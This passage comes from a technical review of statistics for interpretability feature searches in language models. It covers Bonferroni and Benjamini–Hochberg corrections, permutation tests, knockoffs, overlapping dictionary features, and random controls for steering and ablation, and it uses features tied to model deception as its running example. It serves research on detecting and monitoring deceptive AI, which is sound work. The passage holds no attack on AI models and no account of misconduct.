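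The top feature, labeled "cryptographic keys", was 56 times as active on failures as on successes. It fired almost exclusively on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those. Without these prompts, only five features passed, though some of that drop comes from lost statistical power, as only 19 failures remained. Ablating the top feature did not help, as accuracy on the 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

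Holm's correction worked as intended here, because the 146 features probably are associated with failure on prompts from this program. But the 300 prompts are not 300 independent pieces of evidence about failure in general, because the program had only eight objects and one of them caused most of the failures. Shuffling failure between objects instead of prompts would give only eight possible outcomes, so no p-value could go below 0.125. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the search with five random seeds, the original top feature came first only once. The features that replaced it were all in the original top five, so changing the seed affected the order of nearly equal features more than the choice of which features to select.

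*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a ranking of 32,768 features in Qwen3-1.7B. High-ranking features for wrong answers included one for the topic of Nobel Prizes and one for phrases that begin with "In" and a date. In the comparison with refusals, the top features reflected formatting or an attempt to answer, and fired on both right and wrong answers.

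### How many shuffles a permutation test needs

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), because the true labelling counts as one of the arrangements. Meeting the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for 500 selections takes about 42,000 shuffles, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold about 640,000. The Bonferroni threshold takes over 42 million, which for 2.1 million features means computing nearly 10¹⁴ scores. With small samples, it cannot be met by any number of shuffles, because there are too few different labellings. Fourteen prompts in each class, for example, allow only 40.1 million.

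Westfall and Young's 1993 book *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing* describes a shortcut for controlling the FWER. The researcher applies each shuffle to all features at once and records only the largest score. After 1,000 shuffles, she sets the cutoff at the score that 5% of these maxima exceed. If no feature is linked to deception, the chance that any feature passes is then about 5%. The method also accounts for overlap between features, since a thousand near-copies of a feature raise the maximum hardly more than one copy does. But the scores have to be on a common scale, or a few very active features will determine the cutoff for all the others.

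### Running fewer tests

All of these cuts loosen as m shrinks, so it helps to drop unpromising candidates before testing. The remaining p-values stay valid if the filter doesn't use the labels. For example, the researcher could drop features that fire on too few prompts. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how often a feature fires, so the filter would keep the same features under every shuffle. If 100,000 features are left, the Bonferroni cut rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the Benjamini–Hochberg cut for 500 selections rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

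In the search behind their comparison of association and attribution, Guo and colleagues kept only features whose firing rate lay in a range they had chosen without reference to the model's answers. That left 679 of 24,576 features for GPT-2, 329 of 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B, 648 of 131,072 for Gemma-2-9B and 396 of 32,768 for Llama-3.1-8B. Enkhbayar keeps the features with the highest average absolute activation before applying knockoffs, which use artificial decoy features to control the FDR. Such filters can discard real targets. A feature that fires only when a model plans to deceive would be inactive on most text, so it would rank near the bottom by average activation.

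Filtering on the labels invalidates the guarantee. Suppose again that no feature is linked to deception, and the researcher keeps the 1,000 with the largest gap between deceptive and honest prompts. These have roughly the 1,000 smallest p-values out of 2.1 million, so nearly all are below 0.0005. If she applies Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.1 with m = 1,000, the p-value cutoff for a list of 1,000 is 0.1, so all 1,000 pass and all are false discoveries. Bonferroni with m = 1,000 would still let through about 105.

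Feature searches commonly use shortlists like this. The procedure in *Look Before You Steer* (2026) starts with dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072 features, keeps the 300 with the strongest contrast in activation, and then removes those with low output scores. This is a sensible way to find candidates for steering, but correcting the contrasts for only 300 tests would be a mistake because the 300 were chosen from the full dictionary. The researcher has to use the full dictionary's size as m or test the shortlist on fresh prompts.

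Testing groups of features before individual features also reduces the number of tests. The researcher might sort her features into 2,100 groups of 1,000 by the similarity of their directions, and first test whether any feature in a group is linked to deception. The Bonferroni threshold for groups is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, and 42,000 shuffles are enough to produce a p-value that small. If 21 groups pass, she has 21,000 individual features left to test instead of 2.1 million.

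The group tests have already used the labels, however, so she can't reuse the original q inside the groups that pass. Benjamini and Bogomolov, in *Selective Inference on Multiple Families of Hypotheses* (2014), showed that she can instead multiply q by the share of groups selected. With 21 of 2,100 groups selected, a q of 0.1 becomes 0.001 within each one. If the groups are independent, this limits the expected FDP, averaged over the selected groups, to 0.1. With ten selections per group, the p-value cutoff for a single feature is 10⁻⁵, the same as ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would give for those 210 selections. So grouping saves computation without loosening the cutoff for individual features. It can also improve power when a concept is spread over many overlapping features, since a group test can combine evidence that is too weak in each feature alone.

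A researcher with prior evidence can weight the features instead of discarding any. She chooses weights that average 1 and divides each feature's p-value by its weight before applying the cutoff. Under Bonferroni, the features' separate cutoffs still add up to α, so the guarantee holds for any weights she fixes without looking at the labels. Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman proved a similar result for Benjamini–Hochberg in *False Discovery Control with p-Value Weighting* (2006).

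Suppose the descriptions of 21,000 features, or 1%, mention lying or persuasion, and she gives each a weight of 50. The weight of every other feature falls to about 0.5. Under Bonferroni, reaching the same power then takes about 21% fewer prompts for a favoured feature than with equal weights, and only about 4% more for any other feature. Since descriptions often fail to match what features do, this small increase makes weighting by description better than filtering by it.

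### Corrections in published searches

A few published searches have applied these corrections. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm over Benjamini–Hochberg because they planned to read every selected feature's description by hand and preferred a shorter list with fewer errors. Guo and colleagues ran Benjamini–Hochberg separately within each task. After the firing-rate filter, they selected 50 feature–task pairs for GPT-2, 244 for Gemma-2-2B, 481 for Gemma-2-9B and 24 for Llama-3.1-8B.

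In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) corrected for multiple tests in a search of circuits, the networks of components that carry out a task. They tested signals, which are directions through which one component influences where an attention head attends. A language model wrote a description of each signal based on the 40 text passages that scored highest on it. A second model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. Fisher's exact test gave the probability of a result at least this uneven if the description fitted both kinds of passage equally well.

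At an FDR of 5% within each layer, 63% of 13,406 signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% of 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 31% of 22,223 in Gemma-2-2B. When most candidates pass, controlling the FDR makes the p-value threshold only a little stricter. At a pass rate of 63%, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is about 0.03, while Bonferroni over all the GPT-2 signals would require 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. But the 20 high-scoring passages in each test were among the 40 that the first model had used to write the description, so some descriptions may have passed because they fitted those particular passages. Correcting for the number of tests can't remove that advantage. The test also checks only whether a signal has a meaningful description, so a signal that passes may not control any behaviour.

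The evidence on how often researchers make such corrections is indirect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes earlier steering work as taking the top k features by correlation, which involves no error rate. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field's open problems, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could still develop. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by AI agents, the most common consistency failure was missing statistical significance.

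## Knockoffs and the problem of overlapping features

Standard corrections for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg, need valid p-values. Shuffling the labels can provide them for a test of whether a feature is associated with the labels, but not for a test of whether it adds information beyond the other features, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and all the features at once. Standard regression formulas for p-values can also fail when there are many features. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) simulated logistic regressions with 200 variables and 500 observations. Variables with no effect had p-values below 0.001 in 1.5% to 2.3% of cases, roughly 15 to 23 times too often.

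Knockoffs control the false discovery rate (FDR) for this hypothesis without p-values. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) introduced the method for linear regression. Candès and colleagues extended it to any relationship between features and labels, provided the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features.

### How the method works

The researcher generates an artificial copy of each feature, called its knockoff, to serve as a control. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The researcher must also generate the copies without looking at the labels, so that a copy gives no information about the labels beyond what the original features give.

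For normally distributed features scaled to a variance of 1, the first condition is a condition on correlations. If two features have a correlation of r, then each must also have a correlation of r with the other's copy, and the two copies must have a correlation of r with each other. The correlation between a feature and its own copy is 1 − s. The researcher chooses s within limits set by the other correlations. A large s is better, because a copy that closely resembles its original predicts the labels almost as well as the original does.

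She then fits one model, such as a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the labels from the features and copies together. If feature j gets the weight b_j and its copy gets c_j, the knockoff statistic is

W_j = |b_j| − |c_j|

A large positive W is evidence that the feature adds information.

Suppose feature j is null, meaning that it adds no information. The labels then depend on neither the feature nor its copy once the other features are fixed, and the first condition makes the two interchangeable. Swapping their columns therefore gives an equally probable dataset. The swap also reverses the sign of W_j and leaves every other W unchanged, so W_j is as likely to be −0.3 as 0.3. The same argument holds for any set of null features, so their signs behave like independent fair coin flips, whatever the sizes of the W values.

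The negative W values therefore give an estimate of the number of errors. About as many null features have W ≥ t as have W ≤ −t. The researcher can't tell which features are null, but the total number with W ≤ −t is a cautious estimate. The knockoff+ rule picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every feature with W ≥ t. This keeps the FDR at or below q. To see why the rule adds 1, suppose that every feature is null. Half the time, the W that is largest in size is positive. Without the 1, the fraction at that value of t would be 0/1, so the rule would select at least one feature, and the FDR would be at least 50%.

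Knockoffs also take little computing time. Candès and colleagues compared them with a test that simulates each variable many times to get a p-value for the same hypothesis. The test had higher power, but with 600 variables it took about three years of serial computing time, while knockoffs took six hours.

A disadvantage of knockoffs is that the copies are random, so the selection can change from run to run. When Candès and colleagues ran knockoffs ten times on genetic data for Crohn's disease, the runs selected an average of 18 groups of gene variants. Together, the runs selected 38 different groups, but only five appeared in every run.

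### Why knockoffs cannot return a short list

The numerator in the knockoff+ rule is at least 1, so the fraction can be q or less only if at least 1/q features have W ≥ t. At q = 0.1, the method selects either no features or at least ten. By contrast, Benjamini–Hochberg can select a single feature if its p-value is small enough.

The minimum list size matters when a behaviour depends on only a few features. Suppose three features in the dictionary add information about deception. At q = 0.1, any non-empty list has at least ten features, so at least 70% of them are false discoveries. To keep the FDR below 10%, the method must select nothing in at least 86% of runs, since 0.1/0.7 is about 0.14. Using more prompts would not change this limit. The table gives the limit for other cases.

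| Target FDR | Shortest possible list | Highest chance of selecting anything: 1 real target | 3 real targets | 5 real targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25% | 50% | No limit |

Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, simulated a case with three relevant variables at q = 0.2. The method selected nothing in 1,490 of 2,000 runs. The next most common result was a selection of exactly five variables, at least two of which must be false discoveries.

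One proposed version of the knockoff method lets the researcher choose q after seeing the data. In the 1,490 runs where the original method found nothing, this version selected 3.27 variables on average, at an average q of 0.313. Its guarantee is slightly different, in that the false discovery proportion (FDP) divided by the chosen q has an expected value of at most 1. A researcher who wants a handful of intervention targets would probably find a list of three with a stated q of 0.3 more useful than an empty one, because she can test three features causally with little effort.

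### Knockoffs on a language model's features

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to a dictionary of 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The labels came from 4,096 film-review sentences, each marked positive or negative. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, generated their knockoff copies from a normal distribution, and fitted a penalised logistic regression. At q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed.

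The rule requires (1 + N)/129 ≤ 0.1, where N is the number of features with W ≤ −0.158, so N is at most 11. Barring ties, N is exactly 11, because the rule would have allowed a lower threshold if N were ten or fewer. The estimated share of false discoveries is therefore 12/129, or 9.3%.

The accuracy of that estimate depends on the copies. Feature activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, while copies drawn from a normal distribution include negative values and almost no zeros. The feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of inputs, so its column is about 95% zeros and easy to tell apart from its copy's. Swapping the two columns would visibly change the data, so the argument for fair coin flips does not apply, and null features could favour either positive or negative values of W.

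The error may still be small. Candès and colleagues also used normally distributed copies for gene variants, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2. To check the method, they generated artificial labels for the real genetic data from a model they had chosen, so they knew which variables mattered. The FDR stayed under control. The same check would work for dictionary features and would need no new data, but Enkhbayar does not report one.

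Other ways of making copies avoid the assumption of normality. *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) uses a neural network to generate copies in a search for pairs of variables that interact. Standard importance scores failed to control the FDR in this search, because two variables that matter separately tend to get a high interaction score even if they don't interact. *DeepROCK* therefore recalibrates the scores. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2026) proves approximate control for importance scores from many kinds of deep network. The proof assumes that certain rotations of the data leave its distribution unchanged, which is not true of sparse, non-negative activations.

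Several of Enkhbayar's conclusions would be too strong even if the copies were perfect. He writes that researchers can report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the FDR is an average over repetitions and does not cap the errors in one list. As a rough guide, the number of null features above the threshold behaves like the number of heads before the twelfth tail in a series of coin flips. The average is 12, but there is a 42% chance of 13 or more, which would be over 10% of the list, and a 7% chance of 20 or more.

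He also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can miss the threshold because the test lacked power. W was positive for 332 features, so it was negative for at most 180. If a null feature is equally likely to have a positive or negative W, at most about 180 of the positive values come from nulls. That leaves roughly 150 features that add information, more than the method selected.

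About half of all null features have negative W values, and the method depends on these values to estimate its errors. The paper nonetheless describes the features with the most negative values, from −0.297 to −0.445, as actively misleading.

The paper's two measures of signal strength also add little. The average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest, but selecting on W guarantees a gap. If W were just normally distributed noise, the average of the top quarter would still be about twice the average absolute value of the rest.

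The other measure is a classifier's accuracy of 77.4% on its own training data. The paper gives this figure for a model with the 129 selected features in one place and for the model with all 1,024 features and copies in another. The difference matters because a least-squares classifier trained on random labels for 4,096 sentences would get about 57% of those labels right with 129 columns of noise, and about 72% with 1,024.

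Enkhbayar acknowledges that his results show only that the selected features are associated with sentiment, since he did not steer or ablate any of them. The null hypothesis also covers only the 512 features he kept, so a selected feature could be a proxy for one of the 32,256 he dropped.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries often spread one concept over several features, which makes a false discovery harder to define. Researchers distinguish two ways this happens.

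In feature splitting, several specific features replace a general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Under the more formal definition in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the specific features together cover about the same inputs as the broad feature would and barely overlap one another.

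In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. A feature for female names might fire on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature that also encodes that the name is female.

The sparsity penalty in the dictionary's training encourages absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a general and a specific concept whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The specific concept appears only alongside the general one. With one feature for each concept, a token that has both needs two activations of 1, which add up to 2. An absorbing feature that points halfway between the two directions can represent the same token with a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower. The review reports average absorption rates of up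 to about 0.35, and the rates increase with the dictionary's size and sparsity.

Absorption can make a causal test miss a real target. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examined features for the first letter of a word. In one case, the expected first-letter feature did not fire, and an absorbing feature carried the causal effect instead. Ablating the first-letter feature on that word would have changed nothing, even though the model was using the first-letter information.

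Near-duplicate features are also common. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped features with similar directions in two published dictionaries and, for each group of more than three features, counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation. The median group had 1.67 times as many features as dimensions in Mistral-7B and 2.18 times as many in GPT-2.

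### Two near-duplicates under two kinds of test

Suppose a researcher has 400 prompts and two features, A and B, that both respond to lying. Each feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the "deceptive" label, and their correlation with each other is 0.98.

If she tests each feature separately, each has a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so she selects both even after a Bonferroni correction for 2.1 million tests. If she instead tests whether A adds information to B, the partial correlation (the correlation that remains after accounting for B) is only 0.03, which gives a p-value of about 0.5. The result for B is the same, so these conditional tests will probably select neither feature. She would need nearly 100 times as many prompts to detect A as easily in the conditional test as in the separate one.

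If A and B were exact duplicates, like the two coordinates that are equal on every natural prompt, selecting neither would be correct. Given one, the other would add no information, so both null hypotheses would be true.

Knockoffs test the conditional hypothesis, so they have the same problem. A's copy must have a correlation of 0.98 with B, just as A does, so the copy must also resemble A. If A and B get the same s, s can be at most 0.04, so each has a correlation of at least 0.96 with its copy. Enkhbayar's procedure uses one value of s for all 512 features, so a single pair of near-duplicates can make every copy too similar to its original. In the Crohn's disease data, this way of choosing s gave an average s of 0.08, while a method that lets s vary between variables gave 0.57. A low s reduces power but doesn't cause false discoveries.

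Which features the researcher needs depends on how she plans to intervene, so neither answer is quite what she wants. Either feature might be enough for steering, and finding both is redundant. But she may need both for ablation, because the model could still use B after she removes A.

### Counting groups instead of features

Overlap also distorts the FDP. Suppose a list has 40 near-duplicates of one real target and ten unrelated false discoveries. The FDP is 20% if we count features, but 91% (ten out of 11) if we count distinct findings. Candès and colleagues warn about this mismatch in genetics, where researchers may control the FDR for individual variants but interpret a selected variant as evidence about a whole region of the genome.

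For Crohn's disease, their solution was to select groups of variants rather than individual variants. They sorted 377,749 variants into 71,145 groups, so that variants in different groups had correlations of at most 0.5. They then used a random 20% of the 4,913 participants to choose the variant in each group with the strongest link to the disease, and ran knockoffs on these representatives. They counted a selection as correct if the group contained any variant that mattered.

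Using the labels to choose representatives would normally bias the result. Making the copies identical to the originals for those 20% of participants prevented this, because their data then could not favour an original over its copy. The runs averaged 18 discoveries, twice the number in the original analysis of the same data.

A researcher could group dictionary features in the same way, but would have to decide what makes two features similar. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can be completely unrelated. Two features can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together.

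The right measure therefore depends on the intervention. Suppose that one feature fires on lies about money and another on lies about health, and that both have the same direction. Steering with either one adds the same vector to the model's activations, so they are duplicates for steering. They are not duplicates for ablation, because removing one has no effect on prompts where only the other fires. An alarm meant to detect both kinds of lies also has to monitor both features.

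Suvorikova and colleagues derive a formula for ablation that holds if the rest of the model is approximately linear. In this formula, the similarity between two features' effects on the output equals the similarity of their activations multiplied by the cosine similarity of their directions after the later layers have transformed them. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Two features that rarely fire together therefore can't have similar ablation effects overall, however close their directions are.

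Grouping makes the 1/q minimum harder to meet. If the features that add information about sentiment all belong to five groups, knockoff+ at q = 0.1 will select no groups at least 80% of the time. A researcher can avoid this by applying Benjamini–Hochberg to p-values for whole groups, then steering or ablating a few members of each selected group to find out which ones matter.

### Adding a feature's neighbours

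If splitting spreads a concept over many features, some of them may rank too low to be selected. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found signs of this when steering with the top 100 features. The experiment kept the top 50 and replaced the rest with 50 random features from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random versions worked better than the original top 100.

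The paper's method keeps the list the same length but fills part of it with neighbours, the features whose directions are most similar to those of the highest-ranked features. It takes these neighbours from a larger pool of high-scoring features and gives less weight to less similar ones. Steering success rose in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models, three tasks and four ways of scoring features. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. Seventeen were significant at the 0.1 level, whereas chance would produce two or three.

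A control experiment on reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B suggests that similarity causes the improvement. Replacing the neighbours with random features from the same pool lowered the success rate by 2 to 6 points, depending on the scoring method. Using ten times as many top-ranked features also did worse.

Neighbours can be misleading, though. One of the top five features for reducing toxicity was about differing perspectives in relationships, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with a neighbour about programming errors. The top feature for anger had a similarity of only 0.20 with a neighbour for profanity, which is a much more sensible match. If the original feature is a false discovery, the method is likely to add more false discoveries.

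### Crowded features are easier to steer

A feature's neighbours also affect how strongly a researcher has to steer with it. *Look Before You Steer* measured the smallest steering coefficient for each feature that raised refusals by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. It compared this with neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, excluding features that never reached the 10-point threshold. A negative value means features with higher neighbour density tended to need weaker steering.

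| Model | Layer | Dictionary size | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 16,384 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 65,536 | −0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 16,384 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 16,384 | −0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 16,384 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 16,384 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 131,072 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 131,072 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 32,768 | About 0 |

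The relationship holds in most of these cases but is too weak to replace a steering test. It helps rank features but hardly predicts the coefficient itself. A regression on the paper's measurements explained at most 7% of the variance in the coefficient on unseen data. In Qwen3-8B, the features that never reached the threshold tended to be in more crowded areas, the opposite of what the other results suggest. All the experiments concerned refusal, and none measured side effects.

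The proposed explanation is that steering with one feature also pushes the model along the directions of neighbouring features. If two features have a cosine similarity of c, steering with one by α moves the activations by αc along the other. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with a "refusal direction" as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. But that direction was the average of the selected features' own directions, so features near the centre of the group would tend to have neighbours aligned with it anyway.

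If the explanation is right, a steering test can also produce false discoveries. Suppose a feature doesn't affect refusal but has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with one that does. Steering with the first feature at 2.5 times the coefficient used for the second moves the activations just as far along the second feature's direction, so the first can pass the test too. To check for this, a researcher could remove the part of the first feature's direction that it shares with its neighbours and steer with what remains.

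## Random controls: what would an arbitrary feature have done?

A false discovery can pass a steering test because the feature overlaps with neighbouring features, or because many edits change a model's behaviour whatever their direction. Suppose a researcher steers with a feature and the share of deceptive answers falls from 40% to 25%. She then steers at the same strength with 100 random features, and 30 of them lower the share by at least 15 points, so her feature's effect is not unusual. If none of the 100 had done so, she would have good evidence that her feature has a special effect on deception.

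Intervening on random features gives the null distribution, the range of results to expect if the chosen feature has no special effect. According to *SteerCheck* (2026), which proposes a procedure for auditing steering, a comparison with random directions of the same length is the standard evidence that a steering vector is specific to its concept.

### Turning controls into a p-value

If the researcher tests R random controls, and b of them change the behaviour at least as much as her target does, the rank p-value is

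p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If the target were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all R + 1 candidates. The probability that it ranks in the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(R + 1). If 30 of 100 controls do at least as well as the target, p is 31/101, or about 0.31.

The added 1s count the target itself. Without them, p would be zero whenever the target beats every control, and a p-value of zero passes any correction for multiple tests. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) finds that published p-values from random shuffles are usually too low by about 1/R for this reason.

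As with shuffled labels, the p-value has a minimum. With R controls it is 1/(R + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 controls and 0.004 for 250. If she tests 100 features, a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less, and so at least 1,999 controls. Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.1 requires at least 999 controls if only one feature passes, and at least 99 if ten pass. Features that are alike in layer, activity and edit size can share the same controls.

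### Twelve searches for visual attention heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied this test to attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Earlier studies had looked for heads that attend to the part of an image that a question is about, and had ranked heads by how much attention they send there. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices in that ranking:

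- The question identified a picture by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by description ("Find the truck.").
- They read the attention from the last token of the prompt, from the question's tokens or from the answer's tokens.
- The images were comic strips or photographs.

There were 12 searches in all, and the researchers kept the top 100 heads from each, about 9% of the model's heads. Searches on two halves of the same data had 96 to 99 heads in common. But when the researchers changed which tokens they read, a median of only 49 heads stayed in common, compared with 55 when they changed the type of question and 84 when they changed the images. A search can be highly repeatable and still depend heavily on how the researcher set it up.

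They ran two causal tests on every set of heads, each with 400 items. In the steering test, they showed the model a grid of four pictures and pushed the heads' attention towards one picture and away from the rest. The score is the probability of the correct answer when attention is pushed towards the right picture, minus its probability when attention is pushed towards a wrong one. In the necessity test, they blocked the heads from attending to the image. The score is the fall in the probability of the correct answer, minus the fall for an image that does not show the answer.

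Each control was a random set of 100 other heads, with the same number of heads in each layer as the discovered set. Each discovered set had 20 controls, except that the two with a necessity p-value of 0.004 had 250 in the necessity test.

| Question, tokens read, images | Steering score | Average of controls | Steering p | Necessity score | Necessity p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last, comics | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.43 | −0.009 | 1.00 |
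| Position, answer, comics | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.24 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Position, question, comics | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.33 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| Description, last, comics | −0.303 | 0.303 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Description, answer, comics | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Description, question, comics | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.14 | 0.116 | 0.004 |
| Position, last, photos | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.38 | −0.002 | 0.86 |
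| Position, answer, photos | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Position, question, photos | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Description, last, photos | −0.132 | 0.257 | 0.81 | −0.002 | 0.76 |
| Description, answer, photos | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Description, question, photos | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.004 |

None of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than its random controls. Even for the set with the highest score, 0.173, two of the 20 random sets scored at least as high. Without controls, nine of the 12 would have seemed to steer the model, because their 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above zero.

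The individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The two studies whose search methods Kadir and Sonntag combined had each used a single random set. With only one control, a discovered set that scored 0.15 could look much better or much worse than random, depending on which random set was drawn.

The steering result may hold only for very strong steering. Kadir and Sonntag followed one of the earlier studies in adding 10,000 to the heads' raw attention scores for the chosen picture. In a small trial they added 3 instead, and the two sets of heads found with descriptions and question tokens scored 0.87 and 0.79, above all five of their controls. With only five controls, the p-value cannot be below 1/6, so the trial doesn't establish that these heads are special. But strong steering may have hidden a real difference.

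In the necessity test, the random sets scored close to zero, so real effects were easier to see. Seven discovered sets beat all of their first 20 controls, which gives each a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. But with 12 tests, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which is impossible with 20 controls. Kadir and Sonntag therefore compared the two strongest sets with 250 controls each. Both beat all 250, so the corrected p-value is 12 × 1/251 = 0.048. If a single control had done as well, the corrected p-value would have been 0.096. The other five sets may also be necessary, but they had too few controls to pass.

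The rank p-value does not measure how far these two sets stood out. They were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above their controls' average, and blocking either one lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88. A set with a negligible effect can also get a low rank p-value. In a follow-up with new images and 100 controls per set, two sets found from the last token removed less than 1% of the largest possible effect, but they still beat every control because the controls hardly varied.

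### What the controls have to match

A control feature should resemble the target feature in everything except its connection with the behaviour. A poorly matched control can make an unrelated target seem to affect the behaviour, or make a real effect easy to miss.

| Property to match | How a false target can pass | How a real target can be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Edits in the controls' layer hardly affect the output | Almost any edit in the controls' layer disrupts the output |
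| Activity | The controls are inactive on the test prompts, so ablating them does nothing | The controls are far more active than the target |
| Edit size | The controls' edits are smaller | The controls' edits are larger |
| General damage | The target garbles the text, and the grader counts this as a change in behaviour | The controls garble the text, and the grader counts this as a change in behaviour |

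Activity matters most for ablation. To match it, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to a control set one at a time, until ablating the set would remove about as much from the residual stream as ablating the chosen features. The control set may contain many more features than the chosen set, but the two ablations are about the same size.

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, measured how much a mismatch in edit size can matter. They edited the brain recordings given to three models, rather than the models' features. Removing the 8–12 Hz frequency band changed how often features fired 7.33 times as much as removing an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. But the lower band carries much more of the signal, so removing it is a larger edit. When they weakened that edit until both distorted the recording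 equally, the average ratio fell to 1.42, with ratios above 1 in 19 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Dividing the original responses by the energy removed, another reasonable adjustment, gave a ratio of 0.28, which reverses the conclusion about which band has more effect. They did not test language models.

Edits of the same length are not always comparable. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examined directions along which tiny changes to a steering vector cause large, erratic changes in behaviour. These directions made up 1–5% of the squared length of typical steering vectors, but steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in 53–100% of cases. The layers also need to match, because an edit spread over every layer is diluted compared with an edit of the same total length in a single layer (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026, *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions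 Actually Localized?*).

An alternative is to match how much each edit changes the model's output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before the edit, p₀, and after it, p₁:

KL = sum over all tokens of p₀ × log(p₀ / p₁)

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, showed that the way an edit's strength is measured can change the conclusion about the same features. They edited 12 features in Llama-3.1-8B to switch its preferred next word between "is" and "are", and compared two ways of calculating the features' activations. The standard version switched the answer on 175 of 304 inputs. When the alternative edit had the same total length, it failed on 11 of those 175 and switched one other input. When it had the same KL divergence, which is zero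 if the edit changes nothing, the two versions agreed on all 304. On 24 inputs about gender, though, matching the length separately at each token brought the two versions closest together.

Zhang and colleagues matched KL on the same inputs they were testing, which would be a mistake with random controls. If a researcher strengthens each control until it changes the test answers as much as her target does, the controls may produce the effect she is looking for, and a real target will no longer stand out. *SteerCheck* avoids this by matching KL away from the target behaviour, for example on neutral text. This match is also imperfect, since *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) cautions that edits with equal KL on neutral text can disrupt the task to different degrees.

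Controls can also be too similar to the target. Suppose a researcher makes a steering vector by averaging the differences in activation between deceptive and honest versions of many prompts. For each control, she randomly flips the signs of these differences before averaging, to cancel the deception direction. That direction mostly cancels, but so does everything else in the average, and scaling the control up to the target's length restores both. If deception accounts for half of the squared length of each difference, a typical control has a cosine similarity of about 0.56 or −0.56 with the target, however many prompts she uses. About half the controls therefore push the model the same way as the target. *SteerCheck* found that controls made by randomising labels can keep much of the original direction in this way.

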